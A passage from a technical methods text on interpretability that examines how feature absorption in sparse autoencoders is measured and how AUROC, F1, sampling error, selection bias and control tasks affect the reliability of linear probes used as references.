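Feature absorption follows from the penalty that keeps latents inactive. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which one feature always accompanies another. Let f be the direction for "starts with S" and g the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary word with S has the activation f, while "short" has f + g, because it always starts with S. Now give the SAE two latents whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

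| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 ("starts with S") | f − δg | f |
| Latent 2 ("short") | g | g + δf |

On an ordinary word with S, latent 1 fires at 1 and latent 2 does not fire. On "short", latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f + (g + δf) = f + g

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ. If a share p₁₁ of the inputs has both features and a share p₁₀ has only f, the average activity is

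p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the expected activity falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. Training that penalises activity therefore favours full absorption, where latent 1 does not fire on "short". The reduction is smaller in the many SAEs that fix the length of decoder directions at one. Latent 2 must then fire at 1.41 rather than 1, which is still less than the total of 2 when both latents fire.

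Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but the absorption pattern appeared when one feature could fire only together with another.

The proof also shows that matching latents to a probe by encoder and by decoder can give different results. Suppose a probe points exactly along f. At δ = 1, latent 1 has a decoder cosine of 1 with the probe but an encoder cosine of only 0.71, because its encoder contains −g, which switches the latent off for "short". A researcher who looked only at decoders would see a perfect match and no sign that the latent misses "short". Latent 2 has an encoder cosine of 0 with the probe and a decoder cosine of 0.71. Its link to the concept is visible only in its decoder, which is why tests for absorption use the decoder as well.

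### The absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first had to allow for feature splitting, which is harmless because the latents that divide a concept still cover it together. In one SAE at layer 0, for example, latent 7112 fires on words that begin with a lowercase l and latent 7657 on words that begin with a capital L. To detect splitting, they added latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time. If an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they included it in the letter's set of main latents. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01.

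The absorption rate then follows in three steps:

1. Find the test words on which every main latent is silent but the probe correctly detects the letter.
2. For these words, estimate the ablation effect of each active latent with integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating them one at a time. If a letter has more than 200 such words, use a random 200 to estimate the total.
3. Count an absorption if the latent whose ablation lowers m the most has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

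The rate is

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of the probe's true positives

Chanin and colleagues set all three thresholds by inspecting examples, and say that each lies in a range that gives similar results: 0.01 to 0.05 for the jump in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. The cosine threshold is very lenient. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, and roughly one unrelated latent in nine would exceed the threshold of 0.025. This does little harm, because the ablation test provides most of the evidence and the cosine is only used to avoid running the slower ablations on latents that plainly don't align with the probe.

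The absorption rate rose as SAEs became wider and sparser. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They consider the measured rate an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or a main latent fires weakly. The metric works only up to about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it writes the answer, so ablating a latent at the word no longer affects the answer.

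The probe's mistakes can raise or lower this rate unpredictably, even when the SAE stays the same. Suppose 1,000 test words start with a given letter, and the main latent misses 100 of them, all because of absorption. A perfect probe gives a rate of 10%. A probe that misses the same 100 words gives 0%, because words the probe misses are excluded from the calculation. A probe that misses 100 different words gives 100/900, or 11.1%. The formula doesn't exclude poor probes, so a researcher would have to set a minimum F1 for the letter probes separately.

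### The revised score

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a score that would work at every layer and include the cases the original leaves out, where absorption is partial or involves several latents. They had noticed that these cases made up most of the absorption in some SAEs. Their version uses the probe direction instead of ablation, and they call that direction the ground truth for the feature's direction in the model.

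The preparation is similar. They split the vocabulary tokens 80/20 and train a logistic probe for each letter. A k-sparse probe with k = 1 selects the first main latent, and they add others, up to k = 10, whenever doing so raises F1 by more than 0.03.

For a test token with activation x, let a_i be how strongly latent i fires, d_i its decoder direction and p the probe direction, both of length one. Two sums then divide the probe direction's presence in the reconstruction between the main latents and the rest:

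M = Σ a_i d_i·p, over the main latents

A = Σ a_i d_i·p, over the absorbing latents

An absorbing latent is any other latent that makes a positive contribution and has a cosine of at least τ_ps with the probe. If more than A_max latents qualify, only the A_max with the largest contributions count. The token receives an absorption score only if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe correctly classifies its first letter.
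2. The main latents contribute less of the probe direction than the activation contains, so M < x·p.
3. The absorbing latents contribute a large enough share, so A / (x·p) ≥ τ_pa.

If so, its score is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

Every other token scores 0. The final score is 1 minus the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so that higher is better.

The parameters in the appendix make these conditions much looser than they look. Karvonen and colleagues set τ_ps to −1, the lowest possible cosine, and A_max to the total number of latents, so neither excludes anything. They set τ_pa to 0, which any positive contribution meets as long as the activation itself points along the probe. In practice, any latent outside the main set that adds even a little of the probe direction counts as absorbing.

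The revised score catches cases that the original misses. In one artificial example from Chanin and colleagues, the strength of the general feature varied, and its latent fired at 0.22 instead of about 1 when the specific feature was present. The original method would not count this as absorption, because the general feature's latent is still active. With a probe along the general feature, M is 0.22 and A is about 0.78, so the revised method gives an absorption score of 0.78.

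But the score can also exaggerate absorption. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the probe direction. The main latents supply 9, some unrelated latents add 3 and others subtract 2. The main latents fall short by only 1 unit, but the score is 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25, because the method ignores negative contributions. Small overlaps between unrelated latents and the probe can therefore look like absorption, especially when many latents are active.

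Up to a constant factor, the product a_i d_i·p is the amount that latent i adds to the probe's score. Unlike a cosine, the ratio A/(A + M) stays the same if we re-describe the activations with an invertible linear map, provided we rescale the latents' strengths to match their new decoder lengths. But the ratio measures contributions to the probe's score, which may differ from contributions to the concept. If a probe has the weights (1, −0.8) because its second weight cancels noise, a latent that writes along (0, −1) raises the score and would count as absorbing, even though it contains no information about the concept.

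The probe thus has several jobs in each method:

| Step | Original absorption rate | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens can count? | The probe is right and all main latents are silent | The probe is right and the main latents contribute too little of its direction |
| Which latents can absorb? | Cosine with the probe above 0.025, and a dominant ablation effect | Any positive contribution along the probe |
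| How much does each case count? | 1 | The absorbing latents' share of the contributions along the probe |
| What is the denominator? | The probe's true positives | All test tokens the probe classifies correctly |

Only the original rate includes a check on the model's behaviour. If the probe direction is wrong, ablation should often reveal it, because latents aligned with that direction won't affect the model's spelling. The revised score omits this check, which allows it to be used at every layer.

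Karvonen and colleagues also found more absorption in wider Gemma Scope SAEs, so the two methods agree on this trend. Of the seven types of SAE they trained, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. These must reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of their latents as well as from all of them. Both methods use logistic probes for the same 26 letters, so we can't infer from their agreement how either would behave with concepts that are harder to probe.

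### A readable concept without a matching latent

Absorption starts from a latent that nearly matches the concept, but sometimes there is no such latent, even though a probe finds the concept easily. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in an activation of 256 numbers. The SAE trained on these activations has 1,024 latents, of which about 16 fire per event.

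The events were simulated, so the true directions and the model's angular error on each event were known. A linear probe on the activation predicted that error with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single sparse autoencoder latent passed validation for angular error.

To pass validation, a latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on one set of events. It also had to keep its performance when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared only events that were similar in other respects, such as brightness, number of light pulses and direction. They then tested it on new events without adjusting anything. A few latents passed for other concepts. The best one fired on bright events with little noise, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.79 in the matched comparison. The probe's 0.925 is a plain held-out score and does not reflect the additional tests the latents had to pass.

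The SAE seems unlikely to have lost much of the information. Its reconstructions explained 99.4% of the variance in the activations. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction moved the model's estimated direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when the replacement was the average activation. These figures don't rule out the loss of some detail specific to the error.

A more plausible explanation is that many latents hold a little of the information each. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested this directly for the shape of events, another set of properties for which no single latent passed. They fitted k-sparse probes and measured R², the share of a property's variance that a probe explains on new events:

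| Property | Probe on the activation | Probe on all latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the latents together contain as much linearly readable information as the activation. Only concentration of light shows a clear loss. The numbers in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method adds latents step by step and may miss a smaller set that works as well.

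Whether an SAE has a latent that matches a concept can also depend on the layer and the random starting point of training. At the last layer, the best latent for an event's depth in the detector had an AUROC of only 0.60, but an SAE trained at layer 2 had one that reached 0.986 and barely changed in the matched comparison. A latent for noisy events passed every test in the main SAE, but none of the three SAEs that differed only in their random starting point had one that did. If one SAE has no matching latent, that is therefore weak evidence that SAEs in general lack one, and even weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

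The model may not represent angular error as a variable. A probe can predict it by combining properties that make an event easy or hard to reconstruct, such as brightness and noise. If so, an SAE with latents for those properties and none for the error would be working correctly. Another experiment by Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues partly supports this view. They trained a small network to predict the error from the same activation. With all four SAEs, removing the latent for bright, clean events made this network predict larger errors. Removing that latent changed the error of the original model's direction estimates by only 0.03°, so the model hardly needed it to estimate direction.

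## What does an AUROC threshold let through, and what does it reject?

The missing latent for angular error in the neutrino model was puzzling only because a probe could predict the error with an AUROC of 0.925. If the probe had scored 0.55, nobody could have concluded anything about the sparse autoencoder, because there would have been no sign that the concept was linearly readable from the activations. Some researchers therefore set a screening threshold, which is the minimum held-out score a probe needs to be used as a reference.

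If a concept's probe scores below the AUROC threshold, the concept is dropped from the comparison and doesn't count against the SAE. The low score doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the labels may be wrong, there may be too few positive examples, or the model may represent the concept non-linearly.

Omitting the AUROC screen can make a result hard to interpret. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs whose latents form a tree, in which a child latent can fire only when its parent does. To test whether a parent and child have related meanings, it trains a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and treats the probe's weights as the true direction of the child's concept. A pair passes if both latents' decoder directions are among the five that correlate most with the probe. In one SAE, latent 1343 fires on expressions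 of time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly whenever latent 15275 fires on words like "Republican", but the decoder direction of latent 1343 correlates only weakly with the probe for latent 15275. The test therefore rejects the pair, even though co-firing alone made the two latents look related.

Cao and colleagues state no minimum score for these probes. A noisy probe would correlate poorly with every decoder, so related pairs would be rejected too. This risk is probably small for latents that fire often, because whether a latent fires depends largely on a linear function of the activation, which a linear probe should be able to learn. The risk is greater for rare latents, which give the probe few positive examples. The condition on the child's own decoder should expose many bad probes, but those pairs then count as SAE failures instead of being excluded from the comparison.

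### Screening concepts and screening examples

A researcher can drop concepts that the probe detects badly, or only the examples it gets wrong. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, do both. They train SAEs whose latents work in groups, so that one group can represent a concept with several dimensions, such as the months of the year arranged in a ring. To measure first-letter absorption, they score only the words the probe correctly identifies as starting with a given letter. They then average over the letters whose probes have an F1 above 0.6.

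Screening words prevents an SAE from losing points on words where the probe fails, but it doesn't remove bad probes. Suppose the probe for Q finds only 3 of 30 words. Those three words would determine the score for Q, which would count as much in the average as the score for S. The F1 cutoff removes such letters but still allows low recall, since a probe with a precision of 1 needs a recall of only 0.43 to reach an F1 of 0.6. A letter can therefore pass when its absorption score comes from fewer than half of its words, probably the ones where the letter is easiest to read.

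In the main comparison on GPT-2, a small older language model, another latent activated in place of all the main latents for a letter in 8.7% of cases with grouped latents, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. The cutoff is unlikely to have caused this gap, because the probes use the model's activations rather than the latents, so the same letters should pass for every SAE at that layer.

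Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the test to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and animals. They keep the absorption thresholds from the first-letter task and average over families, but it is unclear whether they also keep the minimum F1 for probes.

### The cutoffs in use

Many published cutoffs apply to latents rather than probes. Cao and colleagues count a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, define a feature as recovered if some latent predicts when the feature is active with an F1 above a chosen level. They don't fix that level in their theory, and they report the average F1 when they test SAEs on labelled categories. They do use a fixed cutoff when comparing SAEs of different sizes, where they count two latents as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7. With that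 cutoff, about 70% of the decoder directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) filters labels by their number of positive examples instead of by a score. It uses an SAE with one set of latents for several image and text models, and tests how well single latents predict the labels in Open Images, a large collection of annotated photographs. It keeps only labels with at least 50 positive examples, which reduces 601 labels to 432.

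| Work | What must pass | Cutoff | Purpose | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalili and Mahdavi | Letter probes | F1 above 0.6 | Choose letters for the absorption average | None |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | Latents or groups for a concept family | Recall of at least 0.5 and precision of at least 0.2 | Choose units for predicting the family member | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Latents for letters | F1 above 0.4 | Decide whether a latent represents a letter | None |
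| Peng and colleagues | Pairs of latents | Similarity of at least 0.7 | Match latents between SAEs | Follows earlier work |
| Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | Labels | At least 50 positives | Choose classification tasks | Statistical reliability |

None of these papers screens reference probes by AUROC. The neutrino study did require an AUROC of 0.75, but it required it of latents.

A cutoff on probes determines which concepts the SAE is tested on. Raising it leaves the concepts that are easiest to read, which will often make the SAE look better. A cutoff on latents determines whether the SAE passes the test, so raising it can only reduce the number of concepts the SAE appears to have. If a paper reports "F1 above 0.6" without specifying whether the probes or the latents had to reach it, readers can't tell which effect to expect.

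Any single AUROC threshold is partly arbitrary, because there is no natural boundary at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7. Researchers can repeat the analysis at several thresholds, as Peng and colleagues do for their matching threshold. If the conclusion holds across a reasonable range, it matters much less that they have no reason to prefer one particular value.

### Why AUROC and F1 reject different probes

AUROC doesn't depend on how common a concept is, but precision and F1 do. Take a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, and assume again that the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. The class means are then 2.33 standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of the positives, the cutoff must be 0.84 standard deviations below their mean, which is 1.48 above the mean of the negatives. About 6.9% of the negatives score higher than that, so at prevalence π

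precision = 0.80π / (0.80π + 0.069(1 − π))

When positives and negatives are equally common, the probe's precision is 0.92. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 tokens contain 100 positives and 9,900 negatives. The probe flags 80 of the positives and about 680 of the negatives, so only about one in ten flagged tokens is a true positive.

A cutoff that catches 80% of the positives isn't necessarily the best one for F1. The table also gives the highest F1 that this probe can reach at any cutoff, and the F1 of a classifier that predicts "present" for everything:

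| Prevalence | Precision at 80% recall | F1 at 80% recall | Highest possible F1 | F1 of always predicting "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 4% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from a short formula. A classifier that always predicts "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

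F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

This is the baseline for judging an F1 score, because no classifier that ignores the input can be expected to do better. Above a prevalence of 43%, the baseline is higher than 0.6, so a classifier that has learned nothing would pass a minimum F1 of 0.6. At 4%, roughly the average prevalence of a first letter, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would narrowly miss the same minimum. At 1%, a probe would need an AUROC of about 0.98 to pass. A single F1 cutoff for all 26 letters is therefore harder to meet for Z than for S, even if the model represents both equally well.

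A probe can also fail an F1 cutoff because its decision point is in the wrong place. Class weights that give positives and negatives equal total influence put the decision point midway between the two class means. At 1% prevalence, the probe in the table would then have an F1 of 0.13, although the same direction can reach 0.42 with a better decision point. The AUROC would be 0.95 in both cases.

The right score for screening depends on how the probe will be used. If a researcher only wants to compare the probe's direction with the directions of latents, the decision point is irrelevant and AUROC is the more natural score. If the probe's yes-or-no predictions select the examples, the errors at that decision point matter. Even then, F1 may not be the right measure, because absorption scores ignore the probe's false positives. The probe's recall determines how many of the letter's words remain,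 so requiring a minimum recall would be more direct.

False positives matter a great deal in monitoring rare behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a model decides to intervene, in data where one class is much more common than the other. Its main measure is macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, and it uses AUROC only to show how separable the classes are.

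Using a measure based on precision doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts how many classes of image patch have a latent whose average precision reaches a set minimum. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For a random ranking it is about equal to the prevalence, so the same minimum is harder to reach for rare classes. Another measure in that study gives each class its own baseline, the loss of a classifier fitted with only a constant, which depends only on prevalence.

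An AUROC cutoff can also reject a latent whose detections are nearly always correct. The latent in the earlier example has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71. It doesn't activate on 29% of the positives, which tie with the many negatives on which it is also inactive, and each tie counts as half-correct. Even if it ranked all the other positives perfectly, its AUROC would be only about 0.85. A cutoff of 0.90 would reject this latent but accept the probe whose detections are wrong nine times out of ten at 1% prevalence. The same AUROC cutoff therefore doesn't hold probes and latents to the same standard of detection.

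### How far a score can move by chance

A held-out AUROC is an estimate from a limited number of examples. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation for its standard error in 1982. If A is the AUROC, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set, then

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)}

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

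Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 20 positives and 200 negatives, the standard error is about 0.05, and the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 0.99.

The rarer class accounts for most of this error. With 20,000 negatives instead of 200, the standard error would still be 0.046, because the same 20 positives would appear in every comparison. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, it would be 0.021. The formula assumes independent examples, so the real error is probably larger if many tokens come from the same document.

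Near a threshold, chance can determine which concepts pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and each test set has 20 positives and 200 negatives. Under a normal approximation, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would fail about one time in seven, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would pass about one time in five. A researcher who wants few bad references could require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold, but this would also reject many good probes for rare concepts.

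Requiring a minimum number of positives addresses the problem more directly, provided enough of them end up in the test set. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues match the positives for each label with an equal number of negatives and put 15% of the examples in the test set. A label with exactly 50 positives therefore has about 15 test examples, only seven or eight of them positive. An AUROC of 0.90 on that test set would have a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues instead report the classification loss averaged over all 432 labels. Averaging removes much of the noise, but the score for a single rare label would be unreliable.

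Their screen also doesn't check whether the original activations contain the concept. If an image model doesn't represent a label, we shouldn't expect any latent to predict it, and the loss will be close to 0.69 (the value for guessing on balanced data) however good the SAE is. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues mainly use the results to compare SAEs trained on the same activations, and the missing check matters less for that than for judging how much of the available information one SAE has captured.

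### Choosing the best score and then reporting it

Sampling error becomes an upward bias when a researcher tries several options and reports the highest score. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at each of 40 layers, and the test set again has 20 positives and 200 negatives. The standard error at each layer is 0.06. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 40 scores would average about 0.93. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the layers are tested on the same examples. If the correlation were 0.8, the highest score would average about 0.86, which would still pass a threshold of 0.85 even though the true AUROC at every layer is below it.

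Choosing the layer on separate validation data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, removes this bias, because any luck in the layer's validation score doesn't affect its test score. The test set must not be used for any other decision either, including the choice of penalty and decision point. *Why2Speak* follows this rule by choosing the layer through cross-validation within the training data and only then testing on the other 30% of the examples.

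*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a probe to separate test situations from real deployment. It evaluates the probe's direction at each layer on 120 held-out items and reports the highest AUROC, 0.814, at layer 63. These items were not used to fit the direction, but they were used to select both the best layer and the decision threshold, which gave a balanced accuracy of 0.767. Both figures are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

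The study compares the probe with ten random directions at layer 63, whose AUROC averaged 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102. This comparison favors the probe, because the study picked the best layer for the probe but not for the random directions. If scores varied this much at every layer, the best of 64 random directions, one per layer, would average about 0.72. The probe's 0.814 is still higher, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. But a screening threshold of 0.7 would accept the best random direction more than half the time. The study fixed the directions before a separate experiment on refusals, so choosing the layer on these 120 items should not inflate that experiment's results in the same way.

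The same bias affects the choice of latents. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, and the larger ones had many more candidates for each category. They chose both the latent and its decision point on training data and reported F1 on held-out data. Average F1 was highest in the two largest sizes at every level of three hierarchies, which covered word prefixes, places and species. If they had reported training scores, part of this improvement could have come from searching more latents.

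A separate test set gives a fair estimate for the chosen latent, but it doesn't make the choice more reliable. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues train a classifier on each of 20 candidate latents per label, choose the one with the lowest validation loss and report its loss on the test set. For a label with 50 positives, the validation set has only about 15 examples, so the chosen latent may well not be the best of the 20. The test score may therefore understate what the SAE's best latent can do.

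Screening whole concepts is also a form of selection, so it can inflate the measured AUROC of the probes that pass. Suppose 100 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and a researcher keeps those that reach 0.95 on a test set with 20 positives and 200 negatives. About 14 would pass by luck, with an average measured AUROC of about 0.97. On new examples, their average would be about 0.90. Researchers should therefore screen reference probes on one set of examples and report their AUROC on another.

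On easy data, AUROC may not distinguish between probes. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), probes trained with 100 examples per class reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every penalty setting, so even a very strict threshold would have let every setting through. Because the settings were tied, a rule that took the first one on the list would have picked the strongest penalty, which gives almost exactly the mean-difference direction.

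## Can a probe with a high AUROC still be the wrong reference?

A probe can pass a strict AUROC threshold on a large test set, without a lucky choice of layer, and still be a bad reference. It may have memorised the labels of particular words, or it may detect something that correlates with the concept. Its direction may depend more on the wording of the training prompts than on the concept, and the model may not use that direction at all. Researchers can test for each of these problems, but passing one test is weak evidence that the probe would pass the others.

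### Control tasks and selectivity

Part of a probe's score may come from what the probe has learned rather than from what the activations make easy to read. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure that part. One of their examples was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control version, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

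selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

Suppose a probe gets 95% of the real tags right and 90% of the random ones. Its selectivity is 5 points, and memorisation could account for much of its success. A probe that gets 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points, so it is better evidence about the activations despite its lower accuracy. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second layer but much less selective.

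*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents software that creates control tasks automatically and plots accuracy and selectivity against probe complexity. If selectivity starts to fall while accuracy still rises, the probe has become flexible enough to fit random labels. For linear probes, Ferreira and colleagues measure complexity by the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. If the probe has a single output, the matrix has only one singular value, the length of w, which an L2 penalty already keeps small.

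The software's default control gives each example an independent random label. No probe can predict these labels on held-out examples, so the control AUROC averages 0.5 and selectivity is the AUROC minus 0.5. A control task is informative on held-out data only if its random labels follow a rule that carries over from the training data, such as one label per word. Even that rule would be nearly useless for the first-letter probes of Chanin and colleagues, because their test words were not in the training set. Holding out whole words already prevents most memorisation, although forms such as "short" and "SHORT" could still be split between the training and test sets.

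Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, computed selectivity in AUROC. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, instructing them once to reason step by step and once to give only the answer. They then took the activation at each token of the step-by-step reasoning and inserted it in place of the last activation of the answer-only prompt. They labelled the inserted activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on held-out questions.

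A probe could beat chance by detecting where in the text an activation comes from, because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls. In one, all activations at the same position get the same random label. In the other, they shuffle the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves only that position's success rate.

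| Labels | Average AUROC, Llama | Average AUROC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

For Llama, the selectivity is 0.221 against the first control and 0.284 against the second, so position explains only a small part of the result. These are averages across tasks, and a probe with a higher AUROC on one task can have lower selectivity than a probe on another. Llama's probe for a set of multistep arithmetic problems had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.773 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its selectivity against the first control was 0.132, compared with 0.219 for GSM8K.

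The same selectivity in AUROC reflects a larger difference in class separation near the top of the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.79 give a selectivity of 0.20, as do scores of 0.75 and 0.55, but under the normal approximation the first pair differs by about 2.1 standard deviations of separation and the second by only 0.8. A control also tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. For example, controls for position would not expose a probe that detects whether the reasoning so far already contains the answer.

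### The information-theoretic replies

Two 2020 papers, one by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov and the other by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, framed the problem in terms of information. As Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability*, they pointed out that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. If the text determines the label, a perfect score from such a probe may reveal nothing about how the model organises that information. Interpreting the score requires a baseline or a measure of how easy the information is to extract.

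Voita and Titov's measure of ease was description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label for a yes-or-no concept. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With n₁ labels in the first block, the total is

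description length = n₁ − Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

The sum runs over all labels after the first block, and p is the probability that the probe trained on earlier blocks gives to the correct label. Suppose 1,000 labels are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500, and the first block takes 1 bit per label. If an easy concept needs 0.3 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, the total is 100 + 120 + 50 = 270 bits. A concept that needs 0.9 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third takes 510 bits, even though the final probes do equally well. Independent random labels would take about 1,000 bits, because nothing learned from one block helps predict the next.

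Measuring description length removes the need to choose a separate control task for memorisation, but a short description doesn't identify what the probe detects. For example, a full stop at the end of a text is very easy to extract, so if it predicts the label, the description will be short. For a linear reference probe with a sensible penalty and a clean test set, relying on such a feature instead of the concept is usually a bigger danger than memorisation.

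### Cues that travel with the concept

If a cue is present in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, a probe that detects the cue perfectly but doesn't detect the concept will score a random positive above a random negative 81% of the time and tie them 18% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. A control with randomised labels won't reveal this problem, because the cue is in the activations and predicts the real labels.

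Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation) respectively. A probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy. But each type came from a single dataset, so a probe trained to identify the dataset would have exactly the same labels. The datasets also differed in vocabulary, subject and number of answer options.

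To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the source dataset, the number of options and the response length. They subtracted its predictions and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

The regression can't support such a strong conclusion, because one of its inputs, the source dataset, is identical to the label. Removing the effect of the source subtracts each dataset's average activation, which leaves all three classes with nearly the same mean. For logistic regression with balanced classes and equal means, weights of zero minimise the loss, so a linear probe has almost no signal to learn from. The procedure would have removed a real representation of reasoning type as thoroughly as a representation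 of format. The experiment does show that this design, which Sahoo and colleagues describe as standard practice, cannot distinguish between the two.

Their other checks help only a little. The probe remained almost perfect when they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, so the number of options was not the only difference it could use. They also steered the model along the difference between class averages and compared the effect with that of 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286), which is a reason to doubt that this direction controls how the model reasons, but a test with only 20 random directions is weak. A better design would include each type of reasoning in several formats and test the probe on a format it was not trained on.

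Braun's *Excess Separability* goes further by considering how well one could separate two sets of questions without the model. The aim is to detect contamination, where a model was trained on benchmark questions. A probe is trained to separate the model's activations for suspect questions from those for questions that were not in its training data. The controls are a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of text. Only the probe's advantage over these controls counts as possible evidence of contamination.

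An earlier contamination probe illustrates why such a control is useful. Braun reports that it reached an AUROC of 0.698 on a collection in which the texts the model had seen were older than the ones it had not. Other researchers had shown that a classifier can separate such collections by topic and style without using the model. When the seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset, the probe's AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519, depending on how often the model had seen each question.

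Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's can give misleading results. In simulations with no contamination, tests based on the size of this difference raised false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the control set. Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer, after correcting for the pattern in a matched placebo comparison. On real models, this correction varied with the random split of the data, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution it was meant to improve. The one nominally significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this variation. Ignoring the error in a correction for surface cues can therefore make a noisy result look convincing.

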